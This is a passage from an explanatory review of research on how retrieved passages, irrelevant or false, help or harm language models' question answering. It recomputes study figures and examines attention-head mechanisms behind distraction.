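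Some of these losses come from passages in the real search results that state wrong answers, not from distraction. Other answers counted as losses may be correct, because the reference answers in Natural Questions are several years older than the copy of Wikipedia. A model that follows a newer passage could give an up-to-date answer that the judge marks as wrong.

### Half the known answers lost

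Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured the loss on known questions directly, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model first answered every question without context, and Pandey labelled the questions it answered correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". The models then answered with either passages from a vector search or an "oracle" passage that contained the correct answer. The main results cover the 756 questions for which the collection held such a passage.

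The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's percentages. They apply Cao and colleagues' no-degradation rate to Pandey's results.

| Model | Known questions (of 756) | Known answers kept, search (%) | Known answers kept, oracle (%) | Unknown questions answered, search (%) | Net change, search (points) | NDR, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 98.5 |
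| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 4.6 | −3.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 125 | 46.4 | 54.4 | 6.2 | −3.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 166 | 48.8 | 58.4 | 8.0 | −5.0 | 88.8 |

With search results, the 7B model kept only 48.8% of its known answers, which is catastrophic at face value. But its no-degradation rate is 89%, well within the range that Cao and colleagues describe as surprisingly robust. The smallest model lost all 11 of its known answers and still has the highest no-degradation rate in the table. The main findings of the two studies can therefore both be true.

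Pandey calculates the net effect on the 7B model by weighting the gain on unknown questions and the loss on known ones by their shares:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points.

This seems to understate the loss. The 81.5% and 18.5% shares describe all 1,000 questions, but the gain and loss come from the 756. Among those, the percentages imply the model knew 166, or 22%. The same reconstruction for all four models gives exactly the 2,588 oracle failures the paper reports. With search results, the model lost 85 known answers and gained 47 new ones, a net change of −5.0 points. With the oracle passage, it lost 69 and gained 86, a net change of +2.2 points instead of the paper's +4.2.

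### Reasons to doubt the size of the loss

Known questions start at 100% because Pandey selected the ones the model answered correctly. Any change to the prompt can only lower that score, even if it adds no passages. As in GSM-IC, the model probably got some of them right by luck. Unknown questions start at 0%, so their score can only improve. This selection exaggerates both the loss on known questions and the gain on unknown ones. It doesn't explain the negative net effect, which is measured across all the questions.

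The scoring could explain some of that. Pandey used exact match, which requires the whole answer to equal the reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. One model's answer that the capital of Australia "is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" therefore counted as wrong. Exact match also counts a question as known only if the model answered it in a bare word or phrase. If passages in the prompt then lead the model to write full sentences, it will appear to have forgotten the answers.

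Refusals also count as errors. They made up 24% of the 7B model's failures with the oracle passage, and partly correct or wordy answers made up another 7–8%. Pandey estimates that accepting the partial and wordy answers would raise the model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. But 61% of its failures were what Pandey calls irrelevant generation, in which the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In one such case, the 3B model described the Jutland Peninsula as a large body of water, which would still be wrong under more lenient scoring.

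The four models in the table also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits each, which can make a model less accurate. As a check, Pandey tested an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions from Natural Questions. Its accuracy fell from 24.0% without context to 16.5–17.5%, depending on which of three kinds of search supplied the context. Compression therefore can't fully explain the negative effect, but Pandey didn't measure how many known answers this model lost.

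The most suspicious result is that the 7B model failed on 42% of its known questions in the oracle condition, where the passage contained the answer it had already given. Pandey concludes that the mere presence of context causes the harm. But a problem with the prompt or the scoring would produce the same pattern, since it would affect good and bad passages alike.

Some outside evidence points to such a problem. Across known and unknown questions, the 7B model's oracle accuracy works out at 24%. In the tests by Amiraz and colleagues in the previous section, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 82.4% on Natural Questions with a gold passage alone. Pandey's questions were harder on average, because half came from HotpotQA, and an oracle passage only had to contain the answer's words, not support it. But these differences probably don't explain all of the nearly 60-point gap. The low score resembles those in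 the earlier experiments with random passages, where a faulty prompt had lowered accuracy with gold passages.

### Permission to ignore the passages

Pandey's default prompt told the model to answer from the context, which might have kept it from using its pretrained knowledge. Pandey therefore tried two other prompts with Qwen2.5-3B on 200 questions. The permissive prompt told the model to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The minimal prompt added the passages as reference material with no instruction.

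| Prompt | All 200 questions (%) | Answer in the passages (%) | Answer not in the passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 19.5 | 37.1 | 10.0 |
| Answer from the context | 12.0 | 27.1 | 3.8 |
| Permissive | 12.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 |
| Minimal | 9.0 | 18.6 | 3.8 |

Telling the model it could ignore the passages added only one correct answer. Such a small gain from removing the default instruction is evidence that the instruction had not overridden the model's knowledge, although Pandey treats it as partial evidence that it had. The right-hand column is closest to a test of irrelevant context. Its percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 130 without passages and 5 with them, whichever prompt the model got. This looks like distraction, but the evidence is a difference of eight answers from one small, compressed model.

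### A control that would isolate distraction

A better experiment would vary only the passages in the prompt. Every condition would use the same instructions and answer format, and would allow the model to answer from memory. In the baseline, a short note that the search had found nothing would replace the passages. The other conditions would use random passages, topical distractors or gold passages.

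The researchers would also need to use separate runs to choose the known questions and to measure the loss on them. They could ask each question several times without context, label it as known if most of the answers were right, and then do new runs for every condition. Zhang and colleagues split their runs for the same reason.

Suppose the model then answered 80% of its known questions correctly with the note and 65% with topical distractors. Re-asking the question in a new prompt would account for 20 points of the loss, and the distractors for another 15. Pandey's 51.2-point loss combines both effects, and the study provides no way to separate them.

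### Size and date explain little

Model size could explain the disagreement, since Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 123 billion weights and Pandey's largest had 8 billion. Larger models kept more of their known answers in Pandey's tests, but most of the improvement came between the 360M and 3B models. Going from 3B to 7B raised the share of answers kept by only 2.4 points.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. It gained from retrieval on Natural Questions in Cao and colleagues' tests but lost 6.5 to 7.5 points in Pandey's, and neither the model's size nor its release date can explain the difference. Pandey's paper is newer, but its models are from about the same generation as most of those Cao and colleagues tested.

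The search and the scoring are more likely causes. Pandey's collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five results contained the answer for only about a quarter of the 1,000 questions. In a third study, *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) gave the same Llama model five passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia. They scored its answers to Natural Questions in several ways, including the two below.

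| Search | Score | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Similarity to the reference answer | 0.306 | 0.345 |
| Word matching | Whether the reference answer implies the model's answer | 0.439 | 0.329 |
| Vector | Similarity to the reference answer | 0.307 | 0.424 |
| Vector | Whether the reference answer implies the model's answer | 0.442 | 0.497 |

Retrieval improves both scores with the vector search, but with the weaker word-matching search it improves one and lowers the other. The score that falls probably penalises answers that add details from the passages, since a short reference answer doesn't imply them.

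Dado and colleagues also tested Falcon3-10B with the word-matching search and used GPT-4o to judge its answers. They report the model's average scores with and without retrieval, and the score it would get if a perfect selector always picked the better of its two answers. Subtracting the score with retrieval from the perfect-selector score gives the quality lost to retrieval. Dividing that loss by the score without retrieval gives the share of the model's original performance that was lost.

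| Questions | Never retrieve (%) | Always retrieve (%) | Better of the two (%) | Share of original performance lost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.0 | 47.7 | 55.8 | 21% |
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 62.3 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 9% |

A loss of 9% to 21% is still large for people who ask the affected questions, but it is much smaller than 51%, even though the model is only slightly bigger than Pandey's largest Qwen. The loss is also close to the rough estimate for Mistral-Large, which has over ten times as many weights. Selection must account for some of this loss too, because the better of two answers is sometimes better only by luck.

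These comparisons suggest that when models of this generation retrieve from a large collection, they lose roughly a tenth to a fifth of the answers they would otherwise get right, but usually gain more correct answers than they lose. Models with fewer than 3 billion weights probably lose a larger share. None of the three studies includes a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show whether the loss has since shrunk.

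### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Retrieval can make a model lose answers it knew. It may also lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know. Cao and colleagues couldn't detect this second effect because they told models not to refuse. Pandey couldn't either, because refusals and wrong answers both scored zero.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question, and they used a language model to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. With sufficient context, large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well. With insufficient context, they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller models, including Gemma 2, often made mistakes or abstained even when the context was sufficient.

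Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. It can't have lost that many known answers, so most of the new errors presumably replaced refusals. The prior offers no protection in those cases, because the model had no correct answer to begin with. But Joren and colleagues also found cases in which insufficient context helped a model answer correctly, for example by supplying part of the information.

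### Predicting when retrieval will help

If retrieval helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to use it only where it helps. Dado and colleagues define the gain from retrieval as

gain = log[(quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε)],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive gain means that retrieval improved the answer. For Falcon3-10B on HotpotQA, the gain was negative for more than 30% of questions.

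Signals varied widely in how well they predicted this gain on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. Statistics about the words in the question barely predicted it, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1. The retriever's own scores did little better, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The best predictor was a small network that read the question, the passages and the model's answers with and without retrieval. Its correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, but it requires two complete answers to every question.

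The Internal Prober, a method that needs less computation, runs the question through the language model with and without the passages. It reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything, predicts the quality of each answer, and compares the two predictions. The original weights stay frozen, but small added components learn to make these predictions from 24,000 example questions per dataset. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. This suggests that the model's internal state carries some information about whether the passages will help, even if the model doesn't always use it.

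Dado and colleagues then let the prober choose between the two modes. Falcon3-10B's score rose from 47.7% with constant retrieval to about 50% on Natural Questions, and from 76.4% to about 78% on TriviaQA. These gains closed roughly 24% to 32% of the gap to a perfect selector. The score did not improve significantly on HotpotQA. Selection generally helped more with the word-matching search than with the vector search, whose passages did less damage. The prober needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't work with models available only through an API.

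Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, instead predict whether a whole retrieval system is worth using. They ask a model a small set of questions without passages, with only supporting passages, and with only unhelpful ones. This gives the average gain from supporting passages, G₊, and from unhelpful ones, G₋. They then count what share ρ of each retriever's results are supporting passages. In the simplest version, the predicted gain is

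ρ G₊ + (1 − ρ) G₋.

If supporting passages add 50 points, unhelpful ones subtract 5, and 60% of the results are supporting, the predicted change is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 5 = +28 points. The same measurements of +50 and −5 apply to every retriever, so there's no need to run the model with each one.

Across 14 ways of searching HotpotQA's passages, this method needed 96 answers from the model and was off by 2.75 points on average. Testing every search directly on the same 32 questions took 480 answers and was off by 9.59 points. But in another test, with a budget of 512 answers, the more detailed version of the method was hardly more accurate than direct testing, with errors of 3.86 and 3.92 points respectively.

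In the simple formula, each supporting passage adds the same amount. That fails when a question needs two passages together, so the more detailed version distinguishes between passages that contain the answer and passages that only link to it. Wang and colleagues ran their multi-hop tests on two small models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-multimodal, and found that vector search improved F1 on HotpotQA by 41 points. This task was far easier than searching Wikipedia, because the retriever only had to pick two passages from a short list that included the right ones.

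## False passages against a confident prior

The most direct way to test the prior is to give the model a passage that states a wrong answer to a question it can already answer. If the prior protects the model, a more confident model should keep its own answer more often. Several studies find this pattern, but the effect is often small and depends heavily on the prompt.

### Altering the answer by degrees

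*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which first appeared as *How faithful are RAG models?*, is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers collected pages about drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, along with Wikipedia articles containing dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote nearly 1,300 questions, each answered in its page. The researchers then made these answers wrong by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and swapping names and places for slight, significant or comical variants. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

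One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original page lists as 30 mg. Without the page, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 with the original page and 45 with a version that listed 45. With versions that listed 3, 12 or 300, it went back to 20.

The table covers only cases where either the model's own answer or the page was right, but not both. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

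| Model | Followed a wrong page (%) | Kept its own right answer (%) | Followed a right page (%) | Kept its own wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

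The paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are half those in the second column, apparently because they count all conflicts, including those where the page was right. The second column's figures are the relevant ones for known questions.

Every model followed correct passages more often than false ones, so the prior gave some protection. But GPT-4o still abandoned about three in five of its correct answers when shown a false passage. Some of the reference answers are also unreliable. One gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of over 700 km/h.

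Adding four more documents on similar subjects lowered the rate at which GPT-4o followed the false value from 58% to 38%, and the model kept its own correct answer more often. Topical distractors can therefore reduce the influence of a false passage, much as they do with a correct one. They lowered the rate at which Claude Opus followed a correct page from 90% to 78%.

### Confidence and implausibility

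For the three models that reveal token probabilities, Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer the model gave without the page. Converted back to a probability, this is

confidence = exp[(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln p(*t*ᵢ)],

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the answer's tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6.

The more confident the model was in its own answer, the less often it followed the page. Lines fitted to this rate across ten confidence bins had slopes from −0.1 to −0.45, so raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 made the model 4 to 18 percentage points less likely to follow the page. Confidence mattered more for questions about dates than for questions about news.

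Confidence also protects wrong answers. Llama-3's average confidence was 0.73, but it answered only 23% of the questions correctly without a page.

Models followed the page less often when its value was further from their own answer. Claude Opus followed false values about 30% less often than GPT-4o when the values were altered to the same degree. The olanzapine example suggests that a model's own answer doesn't have to be correct to provide this protection. GPT-4o's own answer for the dose was wrong, but it still rejected 300 mg as implausible. It did not reject a more believable error such as 45 mg.

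GPT-4 followed the page less often when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to adhere strictly to the page. Its confidence also made more difference with the first prompt.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A passage can change a model's probabilities a lot without changing its top answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two scores that capture such changes. The persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* is

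ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ_a P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln[P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*)].

Persuasion is the KL divergence between the model's answers with that context and its answers in general. Suppose a model gives Burton a probability of 0.9 and Gerhardt 0.1, and a false passage reverses the two. The score is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. A true passage that moved the probabilities the other way would get the same score, so persuasion measures the size of a change and not whether it is an improvement. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted score for how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

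The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ_c P(*c*) × ψ(*c*, *q*).

A score of zero means that no context changes the answer. For χ to be an average of this kind, P(*a* | *q*) must be the model's answer averaged over the contexts, which can differ from its answer with no context.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia, a 2023 family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, and asked about 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference tended to grow with model size, and the smallest model showed none.

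Among real entities, susceptibility fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Very familiar entities were rarely highly susceptible, but unfamiliar ones ranged from barely to highly susceptible. Familiarity is also harder to interpret when the training text contains competing answers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes work that applies a version of the persuasion score to facts that change over time or that people dispute.

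### Newer models follow a plain false statement

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model knows each subject. Each question followed one false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis).

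In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, and the user said that a new source disagreed. A third version used only 100 questions, and its prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer to questions about the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the subjects.

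| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / famous (%) | After its own answer: obscure / famous (%) | Told to use own knowledge: obscure / famous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 / 99 | 95 / 71 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 99 | 95 / 72 | 12 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 97 | 96 / 95 | 12 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 / 94 | 64 / 43 | 77 / 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 / 72 | 85 / 54 | 56 / 27 |

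With the sentence alone, fame made almost no difference except for Llama. Some of Llama's resistance came from absurd claims, such as the claim that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

These figures include questions the models couldn't answer, and GPT-5.5 answered only 62% correctly without context. A fourth version of the prompt, which reminded the model of its earlier answer and then stated the false claim, gives results for only the questions each model had answered correctly. A correct prior gave GPT-5.5 almost no protection here. It switched to the false answer on 98% of these questions, Claude on 93% and Llama on 57%.

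GPT-5.5 rarely gave the false answer when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge, which suggests that the sentence had not erased that knowledge. A model trained to follow instructions may handle a statement followed by a question about it as a reading exercise. Its near-total agreement with the sentence may therefore partly reflect how it interprets the request, rather than whether it treats the sentence as true.

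Fame mattered only once the model had already answered. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views then cut the odds of the model switching its answer by roughly a third. The effect was clear in four models, but in Gemini it disappeared under some ways of scoring hedged answers.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found much less resistance, even when the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge. They first identified the model's belief on each question, then gave it a passage that agreed or disagreed with that belief. A later revision of the paper includes GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 gave the answer it believed 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. With an implausible contradiction, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party, the figure was 71.8%.

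Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Sun and colleagues used whole passages instead of single sentences, and they chose questions with more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5.2's prior may be weaker on such questions than on who directed a famous film. The plausible passages also came from the original datasets and weren't necessarily false, so a model that changed its answer after reading one disobeyed the instruction but may not have made a factual error.

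### The 15% result

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the only context. If the question was whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, the passage would state that it does. Ordinary RAG answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly.

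The researchers describe this as a worst case. They didn't test the same questions without context, so their results don't show how many correct answers the passages displaced. Some of the other 85% may have been refusals or hedged answers.

Their main test, which is more informative, uses 2,250 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER (a set of claims to check), with passages that a language model had altered in one of four ways. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in percent. The warning was an instruction to override the context where it conflicted with established facts. The five-step prompt required the model to give the passage's answer, give its own, compare them, find the conflicting claim and then decide.

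| Alteration | No passage | Altered passage | With warning | With five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 43.7 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Logical contradiction | 40.7 | 56.0 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Changed date | 50.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Average | 44.7 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 78.1 |

Gemini scored higher with the altered passages than with no context, probably because many of them still contained enough evidence to work out the answer. It scored 84.9% with the original passages, so the alterations lowered its score by about 22 points. Three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations scored 76% to 79% with the altered passages, but they may have had an advantage because Gemini wrote the alterations.

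### What a strong prior costs

A model that keeps its own answer when a passage contradicts it also rejects corrections. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without the news pages and 97% with the correct pages. If it had kept its original answers despite those pages, almost all of them would have been wrong.

Wu, Wu and Zou tried to make models more selective about relying on their own answers. For each question, they measured the model's confidence in its answers with and without the page. They ranked each answer's confidence among answers produced the same way, with or without the page, and kept the answer that ranked higher. The published error rates again cover all conflicts, so they must be doubled to give the rate for each kind of conflict. After doubling, GPT-4o's rate of following wrong pages fell from 61% to 21%, while its rate of rejecting right pages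 in favour of its own wrong answer rose from 4% to 17%.

The method reduces total errors only if the page is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. If *w* is the share of conflicts in which the page is wrong, the method prevents 40*w* errors per 100 conflicts and causes 13(1 − *w*). *ClashEval* sets *w* at one half, which is probably much higher than in most collections.

The five-step prompt does even more harm with the original passages. It raised Gemini's accuracy by 15 points with altered passages but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% with the original ones. By the same reasoning, it improves overall accuracy only if more than half the passages are false.

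The prior can also interfere when a user wants the model to rely on the passage, for instance in answering questions about a work of fiction. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its prior.

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, describes a model that apparently answered from memory instead of reading. GPT-4o-mini had to use an index to look up entries in a store of numbered pages. The entries were random strings, numbers or encyclopedia facts. With a two-level index and 200 entries, the model got 100% of the numbers right but only 27% of the encyclopedia facts. In most of the encyclopedia trials, it used up its budget of 100,000 tokens without reading any page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model producing answers from memory because the content was familiar.

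Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 100% on the same kind of facts with a one-level index. With the two-level index, it still scored 90% at 100 entries, all of which fit in a single section. Its score collapsed at 200 entries, when it first had to choose between sections. Perhaps familiar content makes a model more likely to abandon an already difficult lookup. Mainen also tested the much stronger GPT-5.4, but only on random strings, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models have this problem.

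### Resisting a false claim is different from ignoring irrelevant text

A false passage gives the model an answer to compare with its own. The model can detect that the two disagree, reject 300 mg as an implausible dose, or follow an instruction to distrust the document. None of these checks applies to an irrelevant passage, because it offers no competing answer. The model has to identify the passage as irrelevant and answer as if it weren't there.

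Gemini's results in the table mostly fit this distinction. The five-step prompt, which is designed to find contradictions, raised accuracy by 30 points when the passage contained a swapped name. With distracting evidence, the gain was about one point, well within the margin of error. The changed dates are an exception, because the prompt barely helped with them even though they were also false claims.

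Irrelevant passages can also cause different errors from conflicting ones. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with each type of passage separately. With irrelevant passages, the models often answered "no", "none" or "0", even though no passage stated this and even when the prompt allowed them to answer from memory. The models may have been reporting that they found nothing in the text, when the question called for a fact they had learned in training.

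GPT-5.5's results suggest that, conversely, a model can readily accept what a document says and still be good at ignoring meaningless text. It followed a single false sentence on nearly every question, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, it lost only about 3% of its correct answers on SimpleQA when given 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions and prompts were different, and changing the prompt alone can take GPT-5.5 from following nearly every false sentence to following very few.

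A strong prior could still help whether or not a passage makes a claim, because in theory a confident answer can withstand a small error in judging what the passage implies. The Pythia results offer some indirect support. Only 6 of the 600 contexts for each kind of fact mentioned any given entity, so the susceptibility scores partly reflect how models respond to statements about other entities, which are topical distractors. But the scores don't separate those contexts from the ones that made claims about the entity. Relevant contexts were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones for at least 95% of the open questions, so the few that mentioned the entity may account for much of the difference between real and invented entities.

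## How irrelevant text reaches the answer inside the model

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they don't show whether an irrelevant passage disables the model's stored knowledge or changes the answer in some other way. With open models, researchers can inspect and edit the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer. Their results suggest that most of the stored knowledge survives and that the damage happens later, while the network forms its prediction.

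### From the prompt to the next token

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the prompt, and each of its layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B) adds something to these vectors. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Small networks called MLPs work on one token at a time and add information associated with it, such as facts about Germany at the token "Germany". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. These logits are separate from the ones that determine attention, but the model turns them into probabilities in the same way, by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum. Only the differences between logits matter, so lowering them all by the same amount changes nothing. Suppose the logits are 5 for Berlin, 3 for Munich and −2 for Computers, and no other token counts. Berlin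 then has a probability of 88%. If its logit falls by 1.1, the probability drops to 71%. If the logit of Computers rises by 5 instead, Berlin drops to 79%.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models raise the logits of tokens that have appeared in the prompt, even random ones. They call this contextual entrainment. They had five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B, complete simple factual prompts preceded by a true sentence or a single random word. The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1-8B.

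| Text in front | Change in right answer's logit | Right answer's probability | Change in context word's logit | Context word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | +0.75 | 39% → 47% | +4.08 | 0.5% → 3% |
| Irrelevant sentence | −1.23 | 38% → 35% | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random word | −1.17 | 38% → 34% | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

An irrelevant sentence made the model 30 times as likely to output a word from that sentence, but the word's probability was still only 1 in 400. Copying alone will therefore rarely put an irrelevant word into the answer. Related sentences helped on average, apparently because they show what kind of answer fits the prompt. Llama's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but not when a sentence about Russian preceded the prompt.

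The right answer's logit fell by 1.23, but its average probability fell only from 38% to 35%. If no other logit had changed, a probability of 38% would have dropped to about 15%, so many competing logits must have fallen too.

Niu and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible by attaching an on/off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They trained the switches to favour the right answer over the context word while turning off as few heads as possible. This picked out 36 heads for questions about capital cities and 30 to 110 for other kinds of fact, or about 3% to 11% of the total.

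On the capital-city questions, the context word ranked 1,757th on average without context and 38th with it. Turning off the 36 heads lowered it to 1,290th. The right answer ranked first in all three cases, so the test showed strong copying but no loss of accuracy. The exact list of heads is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the search five times, it found between 60 and 96 heads, and any two lists shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that appeared in either.

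In Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models with 111 million to 13 billion weights, larger models copied random words from the prompt more strongly but were further from giving them as answers. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the measurements in *Better and Worse with Scale*. Putting a random word in the prompt raised its logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest, while the boost to a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The researchers conclude that larger models get worse at ignoring arbitrary words. But the right answer's logit also rose with size, and its lead over the random word, with that word in the prompt, grew from 5.54 to 8.24.

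### Copying explains only part of the lost accuracy

If copying caused most of the errors, stopping it should restore most of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, provide a test of this. They measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence from its prompt, and found the effect in 26 models with up to 72 billion weights. They then looked for the heads responsible in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. (A base model has only been through pretraining, while instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests.)

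A true sentence about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, lowered the six models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Turning off the 2% to 4% of attention heads that copied across many kinds of fact roughly halved the copying, but raised accuracy only to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Turning off a separate set of heads for each kind of fact removed the copying almost completely, but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. Turning off these larger sets also lowered accuracy without context by 6.8 points, so other damage to the model may have hidden some of the benefit.

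The accuracy losses varied a lot. In a larger sample of the same questions, the sentence cut the accuracy of the base Gemma-2-9B from 57.0% to 7.6%, but that of the instruction-tuned version only from 80.8% to 74.3%. The tuned version's accuracy fell further, to 53.2%, when the text in front was its own earlier answer. That answer was usually right, so at least some of the loss in this test probably comes from the format of the prompt.

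### Following one irrelevant sentence

*The Intrusion Pathway* looks for the rest of the cause. Kukreja and colleagues report how placing different sentences before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changes the logit of "Berlin".

| Kind of context | Text in front | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
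| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers Berlin's logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich does. But the false claim also promotes a rival answer, and the table doesn't show what happens to rivals. The next table uses the study's averages over many facts to compare the change in the right answer's logit with the change in its lead over the strongest competing token, for a short irrelevant sentence and for an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

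| Model | Logit, sentence | Lead, sentence | Logit, paragraph | Lead, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

Adding a short irrelevant sentence lowered the logit of Llama's right answers by 1.45, but it reduced their lead over rival answers by only 0.28 because the rivals' logits fell too. An irrelevant paragraph did more harm than the sentence in every model. In tests of several lengths, the drop in the right answer's logit stopped growing once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

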